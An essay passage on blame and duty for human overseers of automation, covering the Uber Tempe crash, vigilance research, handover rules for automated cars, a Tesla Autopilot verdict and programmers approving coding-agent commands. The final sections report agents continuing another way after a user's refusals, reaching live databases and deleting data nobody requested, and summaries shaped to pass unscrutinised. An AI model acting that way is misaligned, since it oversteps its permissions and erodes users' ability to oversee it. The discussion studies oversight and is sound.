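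In *Death By Uber 4*, a critique of the investigation, Marc Green argues that the NTSB contradicted itself. The agency explained at length that people cannot stay vigilant over a reliable machine, then named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's failures as contributing factors. Green suspects that investigators reserve "probable cause" for whoever had the last chance to change the outcome. He thinks Uber had far more time and knowledge to prevent the death than the operator did, and so did Herzberg, who could have waited for a gap in the traffic.

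The comparison with Uber is persuasive, but it doesn't show that Vasquez was unable to do her part, because several people can each have the power to prevent the same harm. The NTSB's two findings are compatible, since one is about what would have happened if she had been watching and the other is about why she wasn't. Neither is evidence enough to decide whether she could have kept watching.

### How attention declines on watch

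During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they began to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a simple substitute for the radar screen. A pointer moved one step each second around a blank clock face, and twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps. Participants watched alone for two hours and pressed a key at each double jump. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth reported that they missed about 16 per cent of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26 per cent in the second, with little change after that.

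Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, the decline in how often people detect rare signals as they spend longer on watch. Teichner (1974), in *The Detection of a Simple Visual Signal as a Function of Time of Watch*, put at least half of the loss in the first 15 minutes. How people organise the work also affects the decline. Mackworth's participants showed no such decline when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, and a telephone message asking them to do better restored their performance for a while.

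Researchers still dispute the cause. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008), in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, argue that watching uses up attentional resources faster than a person can replenish them. Others think the task is too dull to hold attention. Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015), in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention*, propose that the resources stay constant while the person's control over them weakens, so more and more of them go to mind-wandering.

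Another possibility is that people who learn that signals are rare simply demand more evidence before they press the key. *Meta-Analysis of the Sensitivity Decrement in Vigilance* (See, Howe and colleagues, 1995) pooled 42 studies and found that people also become worse at telling signals from other events. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) found evidence of greater caution, poorer discrimination and lapses of attention.

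What a tired watcher can do depends on why their performance has declined. Someone who has only become more cautious still sees the signal and could report it. Someone who has exhausted a limited resource may be unable to do better without a rest. If control of attention weakens, a person might be able to pay attention at any given moment but not at every moment of a long shift. On all of these accounts the ability declines without disappearing, and Mackworth's participants still caught more than 70 per cent of the jumps at the end of two hours.

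However, the vigilance decrement can't explain most of what Vasquez did. Mackworth's participants missed signals while they were supposed to be watching the clock and had little else to look at, whereas Vasquez was looking away from the road. Her longest glance away, 26.5 seconds, came on the same stretch of road during her first loop, about 15 minutes after she left Uber's garage. This looks more like a habit than like attention declining over a trip.

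Automation complacency fits that pattern better. The driver had completed the route more than 70 times in autonomous mode. The research that the NTSB reviewed, from simulated industrial plants to air traffic control, indicates that people detect failures less reliably when failures are rare, so more reliable software can weaken oversight. Wired recounts that in 2013 Google let employees commute in its self-driving prototypes on condition that they watched the road. Some typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes or slept, and Google ended the trial within weeks.

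Uber's operators had similar trouble. Adam Caplinger, who tested cars for Uber in Pittsburgh, took a photo at a red light on his first day alone and reported himself. Managers then showed him footage of him still typing after the car had moved off, which he did not remember doing. This suggests that operators can fail to notice their own lapses, and so cannot always decide to correct them.

### The show on the phone

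Streaming a television show is a deliberate act, not a lapse of concentration. Vasquez's account began streaming at 9:16 pm, about three minutes before the car reached a public road, and was still streaming when the car hit Herzberg. According to the NTSB, she had put a phone at the bottom of the centre console before setting off. While the car was moving, she looked down in that direction 34 per cent of the time, nearly 11 minutes in all. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes.

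Many people could have refrained from starting the show, including people who could not have kept their attention on the road for a whole shift. Uber had banned phone use and covered the ban in the first week of training. When she started the show, she had not yet had time to get bored with the drive. If she later became too absorbed to look up, she had contributed to her own inability, like the driver with epilepsy who knows the risk and drives anyway. On Vranas's account of such cases, she had already breached a duty when she set up the distraction.

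Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison (2022), dispute that she was watching anything. In *Demand For Dismissal*, a letter to the prosecutors, they maintain that her personal phone was on the passenger seat, playing the show through the car's speakers, and that Uber allowed operators to listen to shows. They say the phone near her knee was her work phone, on which Uber required her to follow messages from headquarters.

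An advocate wrote the letter, and its claims were never tested at trial. It also conflicts with what Vasquez told the NTSB. She said that her personal phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no such use.

Green thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the driver was watching a show or reading work messages, because either way the uneventful loops had made her comfortable looking away. That may explain her behaviour equally well in both cases, but her duties differ between them. If Uber required her to read messages while the car was moving, it gave her two tasks that she could not do at the same time. She would have had a duty to watch the road or to read the screen, but not both at once, and Uber would be largely at fault for that arrangement.

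### What the prosecutors decided

The Maricopa County Attorney's Office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. The Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), replied in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but gave no reasons. She added that the crash video probably did not show events accurately, and recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen" that night. Since Uber was no longer a possible defendant, Maricopa County no longer had a conflict of interest, and the case returned there. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

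Prosecutors in Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and on July 28, 2023 the judge placed her on three years of supervised probation. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) lists the offence as "undesignated", so the court could later classify it as a felony or a misdemeanour.

At the hearing, the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer answered that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, so a crash was only a matter of time. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) quotes both. The prosecutor's description was inaccurate even by the NTSB's account, because Uber had also made Vasquez responsible for recording events when it removed the second operator.

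The driver was the only person the criminal courts punished for the crash. Her guilty plea to endangerment does not establish that she could have saved Herzberg. The decision not to charge Uber concerned only criminal liability, so it leaves open whether the company did anything wrong.

### Moral crumple zones

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) mentions the Tempe crash at the start, when it was still unclear whether Vasquez would face charges. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, whereas an operator who serves as a moral crumple zone shields the technology by taking the blame. Elish also describes operators as prone to become "liability sponges". An operator is a moral crumple zone only if they had limited control and other people wrongly hold them responsible.

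One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she also points to the misleading instruments and to managers who had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

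Her other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. After ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, the pilots put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover. Elish connects their errors to the design of modern flight automation, which does most of the flying but returns control to the crew in the hardest situations.

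The operators at Three Mile Island lacked information, and the pilots lacked practice at the task they suddenly had to perform. Vasquez had enough of both to brake for a pedestrian. She could take full control of the car at any time, but she had no control over the software's blind spots, the disabled Volvo brakes or the number of people in the car. Her case therefore fits Elish's concept only in part. If the NTSB is right about the phone, she can rightly be blamed for not watching the road, but blaming her for the whole death is a misattribution because it holds her responsible for risks that Uber created and she could not remove.

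### Whom people blame

Experiments give some support to Elish's worry that blame moves towards the human. In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge hypothetical crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver was in charge and the other could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine shared the car and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

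In Tempe both made mistakes, since the software failed to predict the collision and the operator failed to intervene. The experiment suggests that the public will tend to underrate the software's part in such a crash. But the human in these stories had made an error, so the results do not show that people blame an operator who could not have prevented the crash. They are evidence that people divide blame unfairly, which is the part of Elish's idea that fits Vasquez best.

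Operators' own sense of responsibility seems to depend more on what they could do. In *Don't blame me*, the 2026 experiment on drone oversight, 274 participants watched an autonomous delivery drone get into ten critical situations. A sound signalled each handover, and ten seconds later participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action. A simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the actions available, depending on the group. In the last situation, every action led to a crash.

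Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly. So one real alternative was enough to make people feel responsible. The groups also did not differ significantly in how much responsibility they assigned to the AI's developer, so participants who felt less responsible did not shift that responsibility to the developer.

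Vasquez had more than one real option until shortly before the impact, so she is closer to the participants who had a choice. But all the participants were alerted and had ten seconds to take in the situation. The experiment measured how people feel after choosing under time pressure, and it offers no evidence about people who have stopped watching because nothing ever happens. It also did not measure whom outsiders would blame.

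### What an operator can deserve blame for

Suppose another operator had kept her phone in her bag and her eyes on the road for 40 minutes, then daydreamed for four seconds as Herzberg stepped into the lane. She would have had the same few seconds to brake as Vasquez. But in a fleet that drives the same loops tens of thousands of times, some operator is bound to have such a lapse, however conscientious they all are. It would be wrong to single her out for blame, even though looking harder at that moment would have saved a life. Uber could expect her to make a proper effort to stay attentive, but it could not fairly make her perfect attention the only protection for people on the road.

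According to the NTSB's account, Vasquez did not make that effort. She could have left the phone alone, and she knew the rule. Complacency makes her conduct easier to understand and perhaps less blameworthy, since Uber had put her in a situation that wears down most people's discipline and then hardly ever checked on her. But it does not remove the duty. She deserved blame for deciding to divide her attention and for repeatedly deciding to continue, since those decisions were more clearly within her control than the outcome was.

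The test driver's last chance to prevent the death came a second or two before the impact. Uber had earlier and less demanding chances, which did not depend on anyone being alert at 9:58 on a Sunday night. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift with a break after two, and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber could have limited driving time and brought back the second operator at any time before the crash, since it had put two people in every car until autumn 2017.

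## Drivers who must take back control from an automated car

Uber expected Rafaela Vasquez to watch the road for a whole shift in case its software missed something. Anyone who buys a car that steers itself but needs supervision has much the same task. Some newer systems let drivers look away, on condition that they take back control within seconds when an alarm sounds.

### Watching the road and answering a request

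SAE International, an engineering body that sets vehicle standards, grades driving automation from level 0 (none) to level 5 (full). At level 2, the car steers and controls its own speed, while the driver monitors the road and must be ready to intervene at once. At level 3, the software monitors the road, and the driver may read or watch a film and must take over only when the car issues a takeover request. Tesla's Autopilot is a level 2 system, and the United Nations places what it calls driver control assistance systems at the same level. By contrast, the British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes a system that performs the driving task instead of the driver.

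These duties require different abilities. A level 2 driver has to notice hazards that nobody points out, possibly after hours in which nothing went wrong, and so can suffer the same loss of vigilance as Uber's operators. A level 3 driver only has to notice an alarm, but must then make sense of traffic they have not been following.

The levels also differ in who must catch the software's mistakes. In Tempe, the software gave no useful warning about Elaine Herzberg. A level 2 driver would still have had a duty to brake for her, but a level 3 driver who was reading, as the system allows, would have had no duty to look out for her, because no request to take over had come.

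### The ten-second rule

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) specifies how a level 3 car must hand back control to the driver. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods without the driver's input, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original version capped the speed at 60 km/h, and the current one allows up to 130 km/h.

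When the system needs the driver, it must issue a "transition demand" and keep driving in the meantime. Within four seconds it must escalate the warning and add vibration. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", switching on its hazard lights and slowing to a stop. It may not start this manoeuvre until at least ten seconds after the demand began, and the driver can still take over while the car is slowing. The regulation allows the car to begin stopping immediately after a severe failure, such as a brake failure or a sudden loss of tyre pressure.

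The ten-second rule remains in force. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments* (2022), a web page that tracks changes to the regulation, summarises four later supplements and mentions no change to the rule. But manufacturers may soon have another route to approval. In July 2026 the United Nations (2026) circulated a draft regulation on automated driving systems in general, which will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new regulation from Regulation 157.

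### Three hundred metres

At a motorway speed of 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car travels 300 metres in ten seconds. Suppose a barrier closes the lane 300 metres ahead, and the car asks the driver to take over but will not brake by itself. Braking at 5 m/s², which is firm but short of an emergency stop, takes 90 metres from this speed. The driver must therefore start braking within the first 210 metres, which leaves only seven of the ten seconds to notice, understand, decide and act.

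Suppose the driver needs one second to notice the alarm, three to see what is wrong, one to decide to brake, and two to put down a phone and reach the pedal. The driver starts braking after seven seconds, and the car stops just short of the barrier. A driver who takes one second longer and brakes equally hard hits it at about 62 km/h.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes similar stages and counts the repositioning of hands and feet separately. It cites an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms from another task to the controls than to perceive and process the request. A driver can reach for the wheel while looking up, so adding the times for each stage may overstate the total.

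Regulation 157 gives the driver more protection than this example does. Until the driver takes over, the car must be able to stop by itself for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane. When the need for the driver is foreseeable, as at a motorway exit, the car must request a takeover early enough that it can still stop before that point. At 30 metres per second, a car that waits ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the maximum normally intended for this manoeuvre, needs about 413 metres to stop. The driver can also respond during the seven and a half seconds of braking.

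### How long drivers take

Takeover time is the time a person needs to resume control. Zhang and colleagues combined the results of 129 experiments on 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. The clock started when the car issued a request or a hazard appeared, and stopped when the participant braked, steered or pressed a button. The experiments yielded 520 mean takeover times, one for each group and condition. These averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

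Holding a device such as a phone added an average of 1.33 seconds to the time drivers took to take back control, compared with 0.29 seconds for a visual task that left the hands free. Participants were about a second faster the second time they took over, which suggests that experiments with repeated trials may underestimate how long an unpractised driver takes. The averages also exclude some participants who never responded.

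Drivers also take longer to regain control when they are given more time. The mean of 19.79 seconds came from an experiment that gave participants a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish drivers' ability to take over quickly from their motivation to do so. Someone who spends 20 seconds adjusting the seat and checking the mirrors may have been able to take over in three, so a slow response doesn't prove that the driver couldn't have responded faster.

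Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017) measured how long 26 drivers took to resume control when there was no emergency. The drivers, aged 20 to 52, drove a simulator at 70 mph, with and without a distracting task. According to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. The slowest response took far longer than the ten seconds in Regulation 157, but it doesn't show that the same driver would have needed more than ten seconds if an urgent alarm had been sounding.

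### Why the average driver is the wrong standard

Suppose nine drivers can each take back control in two seconds, and a tenth, trying just as hard, needs twelve. The mean is three seconds, so a regulator who doubled it to be safe would allow six, half of what the tenth driver needs. If "ought" implies "can", the tenth driver has no duty to take over within six seconds, even though the others can easily do so.

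Eriksson and Stanton criticise the practice of designing handovers around mean or median takeover times. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports their advice to consider the whole range. But the range among 26 volunteers will miss rare cases, and Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes may depend on these. They mention drivers who have fallen asleep, whose takeover times might lie beyond the 99.999th percentile. Only one handover in 100,000 would take that long, but a fleet of 10,000 cars would make 100,000 handovers a day if each car handed over ten times. Zhang and colleagues say their results cannot establish how many seconds would be safe.

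Regulation 157 requires the car to check that the driver is available, because a longer time limit would not help much if the driver were asleep. The car must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the past 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the driver doesn't react within 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand.

### Fast responses that make things worse

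A driver can also take over too quickly. Many experimenters measure takeover time up to the moment the steering wheel has turned two degrees or the brake pedal has moved a tenth of the way. By that measure, a driver who swerves in panic may score better than one who checks the mirror first. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which people with little time or a heavy mental load responded fast but braked or steered dangerously hard. They also describe a review of eleven experiments, which found that people with more time took over more slowly but better.

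Employers and regulators should therefore not define the driver's duty by how quickly the driver takes over. A driver who spends six of the ten seconds looking around is probably doing a better job than one who grabs the wheel after two. Regulation 157 takes some account of this, because how hard a driver must turn the wheel to override the system depends partly on whether the car detects that the driver is attentive. A driver counts as attentive just by looking at the road or the mirrors, but may not yet understand what is happening on the road.

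### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Level 2 drivers are not guaranteed ten seconds to take back control, because they are supposed to be watching already. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

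McGee had a duty to watch the road and, as far as the reported facts show, was able to do so. He could have left the phone where it fell until he stopped the car. Even so, in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts the damages at $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million to punish Tesla.

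In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused Tesla's request to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. According to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026), Tesla had objected to the jury hearing Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot. I think such claims are relevant because a driver who overestimates a system may see less need to watch it.

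In a lawsuit over a fatal crash in California, another judge, Vince Chhabria, found the name "Autopilot" itself misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed. Tesla settled before the case reached a jury, according to *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

The jury's percentages divide responsibility for a harm that has already happened. McGee still had a full duty to watch the road, not two thirds of one, and the verdict means Tesla had also failed in a duty of its own.

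Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and several organisations filed briefs supporting it in July 2026. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the $200 million in punitive damages has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This argument is weak on its own, since punitive damages punish a defendant's own conduct, which may be bad even if someone else contributed more to the crash. The foundation also denies that Tesla did anything reprehensible, which would be a much better argument if true. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, with those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times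 the compensatory damages.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), which lists the appeal as pending, objects that the verdict would give carmakers a duty to adopt features not standard in the industry. Carmakers do need to know in advance what the law requires. But if they only had to match their competitors, no carmaker would have a duty to be the first to install a safeguard against distraction, even if it could do so easily and knew that drivers often look away.

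### Whether enough time makes the duty fair

At level 3, a rule that guarantees drivers time to take over removes one good reason to call their duty unfair. According to a review of 17 experiments cited by Zhang and colleagues, ten seconds is adequate, though this depends on the driver's state and the circumstances. Most people who are awake and in the driver's seat can probably respond within that time, but it is less certain that they can understand the situation well enough to drive safely.

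Regulation 157 protects slower drivers mainly by requiring the car to stop if nobody responds. A late response then need not cause a crash, so other people's safety doesn't depend on every driver responding as fast as the average. Stopping also has risks, since another vehicle may hit a car standing in a motorway lane. The regulation allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes while stopping, for example to reach the hard shoulder.

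The driver's remaining duty is to stay awake, keep the seat belt on, remain within reach of the controls and respond to requests to take over. Almost anyone fit to drive can do this. Someone who decides to take a nap is to blame for being unable to respond, like Adams, who went to the cinema when he had promised to meet Brown. Holding a phone is a less clear case. The regulation requires the car to switch off films and games on its own screens when it issues a takeover request, but the car can't do the same to a phone in the driver's hand. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld tasks wherever a takeover may be urgent, which seems a small restriction on someone who doesn't have to drive in the meantime.

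It would be unfair, however, to hold the driver responsible for what the car does during the ten seconds. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, says in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. Suppose the car hits something six seconds after the request, while the driver is still working out what is wrong. The driver has not breached the duty to take over, because they still had four seconds to do so.

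The driver's duty is harder to define when a failure is severe. If a tyre bursts at 130 km/h, a driver who was reading, as the regulation allows, may have only a second or two to control the car. Some drivers would manage it, and others could not even if they tried their best. The driver can have a duty to try, but a duty to prevent the crash would be unfair to anyone who needs more time. As with harm that unfolds too fast for any handover, people have to provide the protection beforehand, for example by building a car that can stay in its lane on a burst tyre.

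## Programmers who approve the actions of coding agents

A programmer whose coding agent asks for permission to run a command can take an hour to decide, because the agent waits for an answer, whereas a driver who hears a takeover request has only seconds to respond. Lack of time should therefore not prevent the programmer from overseeing the agent. Yet Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which people approved a clearly dangerous command more than six out of seven times.

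### What a permission prompt asks

A permission prompt is a message in which an agent proposes an action and the user allows or refuses it. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode in which it asks before it edits files, runs tests or executes most commands. The user, a "gate" in Baum and Laux's terms, can approve an action once or allow it from then on.

In August 2026 Anthropic's documentation told users that they were "responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval". To do that, a user has to work out what the command would do, whether it belongs to the task, and whether anyone could undo it. The approval prompt may not help much. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves whatever code the script contains. Anthropic warns that an approved shell command, a typed instruction to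 the operating system, can write anywhere the user's account can. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, found that user review played a part in 105 of them. It attributes 80 reports to users who had switched on automatic approval and 31 to prompts that showed a command without its effect on the files.

Refusing an agent's requests may also achieve less than it seems to. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom had refused several requests while debugging. After a while the agent stopped asking and continued another way. It may have found a harmless alternative rather than breached the refusals, but the practitioner could not tell.

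### One dangerous command among many

For Anthropic's experiment, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work in a test environment. They knew that they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did not run anything dangerous. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6 per cent). When Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, a separate AI model that decides whether to block an action, it blocked 937 of them (89 per cent).

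Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

People refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised when the dangerous prompt appeared, so testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have differed from the others in ways besides tiredness.

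Anthropic was studying its own product and had a commercial reason to welcome the result, because it was about to make the classifier the default. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it disappeared. Their level of expertise is also unclear, because Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its text but as "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which the programmer Willison (2026) reproduces. Willison readily believed that people who must click "OK" every few steps will not keep themselves safe, but he pointed out that the classifier still let 11 per cent through.

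### What users do with their own code

Data from real use avoid some of these problems. Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, but this figure alone proves little, because most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful reader would also approve. The number of users who have arranged not to see the prompts is more informative. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent have either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

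However, users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Part of the difference must be that rejecting a plan can be a way to revise it. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that someone who rejects a plan can stay in planning mode and tell the agent what to change, so many rejections are probably ordinary disagreements about how to build something. The figure is therefore not evidence that users would catch 39 per cent of dangerous plans, but it does show that the same people, using the same tool, will read a proposal and object when it comes in a form they can judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and side-by-side previews of file changes give users the most information, while most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line.

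Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded each one for how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that nobody had explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. This comparison is much weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Anyone who followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes personally would have used manual approval for the riskiest work, which alone could make manual sessions look more harmful.

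### Unable, careless or badly served

The experiment does not show whether the testers could have recognised the command as dangerous. If they could not, they lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and had no duty to refuse it on those grounds. If they could have recognised it but did not look, they were able to refuse it. Anthropic could have tested this by showing the same people the same commands one at a time, with nothing else to do, and asking whether each was dangerous, but it reports no such test.

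The fall from 17 to 5 per cent suggests that testers' attention declined, since people don't forget what a deletion command does within an afternoon. By the end, testers refused the dangerous command hardly more often than Claude Code's users refuse prompts in general (3 per cent). The two groups are different, but the similar rates suggest that many testers had stopped distinguishing between commands. Approval fatigue, the habit of approving without looking that develops when prompts keep coming, resembles the decline that Mackworth found in people watching his clock. But it can't be the main explanation for the testers' failures, because about 83 per cent of them approved the command even early in a session, before 50 prompts had tired them.

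Some failures to read permission requests may be carelessness. Salerno and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey. Of the 107 practitioners who answered its questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 20.6 per cent said they approved by default and 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time. These self-reports probably overstate how careful people are. But 76.6 per cent also said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain wider privileges, so they can look harder when they think it matters. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver some work and deciding to read nothing, which was a choice about how to spend time rather than an inability to read.

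Still, people with less expertise can do better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The prompts described each action in plain language. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1 per cent of those the task required.

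The gap between 59.6 and 13.6 per cent has several possible causes. Yan's participants saw few prompts, could understand them, and found that more than a third involved unrequested actions, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command per session. Reducing the number of prompts was not enough by itself. In another of Yan's groups, a model handled eight routine actions and passed the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. That group blocked 53.9 per cent. Participants also could not tell how well they were protected, since they reported similar levels of control under every arrangement, including one in which they set rules in advance and blocked less.

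The most likely reading is that most programmers can judge most single commands, that many choose not to, and that the task makes that choice tempting. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and a proper check takes 30 seconds. Checking everything would take an hour and forty minutes. A programmer can spend that time, so the principle that "ought" implies "can" doesn't cancel the duty to check any particular command. But the programmer would lose much of the benefit of using the agent and would have to stay alert through about 200 checks, almost all of harmless commands. As with Uber's test drivers, a company can fairly ask for a proper effort but can't reasonably rely on it as the main protection for a live database.

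Adding prompts may weaken the barrier. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines with each request, and finds that a system that requests approval for more actions can be less safe than one that requests it for fewer. The result comes from a model with no human participants, but it is consistent with what the testers did.

### When the machine checks better

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticizes commercial agents for often making users choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they have little control over. Anthropic has made automatic review the default. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", and by November this was the built-in setting for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Routine actions go ahead, and a classifier reviews riskier ones before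 they run. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

The user's duty to inspect every command lapses here because it has lost most of its purpose, which was to prevent harm, and not because the user is unable to fulfil it. In the experiment, a person checking everything alongside the classifier would have added six catches to its 937, raising the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. That hardly justifies an hour and forty minutes a day. Someone who insisted on manual approval and then clicked through the prompts would be choosing worse protection for everyone who depends on the code.

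That reasoning relies on how people behave on average. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an earlier version, concedes that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for anyone who approves each action carefully. That version missed about nine (17 per cent) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

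The user knows what they meant, and the classifier lacks that information. A duty to state the limits of a task clearly is therefore easy to fulfil and remains useful however good the classifier becomes at recognising destructive commands.

Anthropic also continues to recommend that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers use. This is consistent with its evidence that people review poorly, because high-stakes changes are fewer and a programmer who has set time aside for one knows that it matters. Two of the conditions that made the testers fail, the number of prompts and the rarity of danger, are then much weaker. Anthropic controls the third, the uninformative prompt. If it wants users to review a change to a live database, it should show them which data the change would delete and whether a backup exists. Salerno and colleagues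 similarly recommend that prompts state whether the user can reverse the action.

It is harder to know when a high-stakes change is coming. In auto mode, the agent may reach the live database during an ordinary task, as the PocketOS agent did, and the user may hear about it only afterwards. To be sure of preventing harm, most users therefore have to act before the session starts, by choosing manual approval for work near live systems or by keeping the passwords to those systems out of the agent's reach.

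### Overseers who lose their skill

A programmer who reviews only the rare, dangerous changes needs to be good at reviewing them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that using agents weakens the skills this requires, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", which is that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare case that the machine can't handle. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 were similarly unprepared when the autopilot disconnected.

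According to Mitchell and colleagues, people who delegate work have fewer occasions to look for evidence, doubt an answer or build knowledge of a system. Those who learn a task with an agent's help may never learn enough to oversee the agent. Experienced developers fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. The harm could also reinforce itself. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve without scrutiny.

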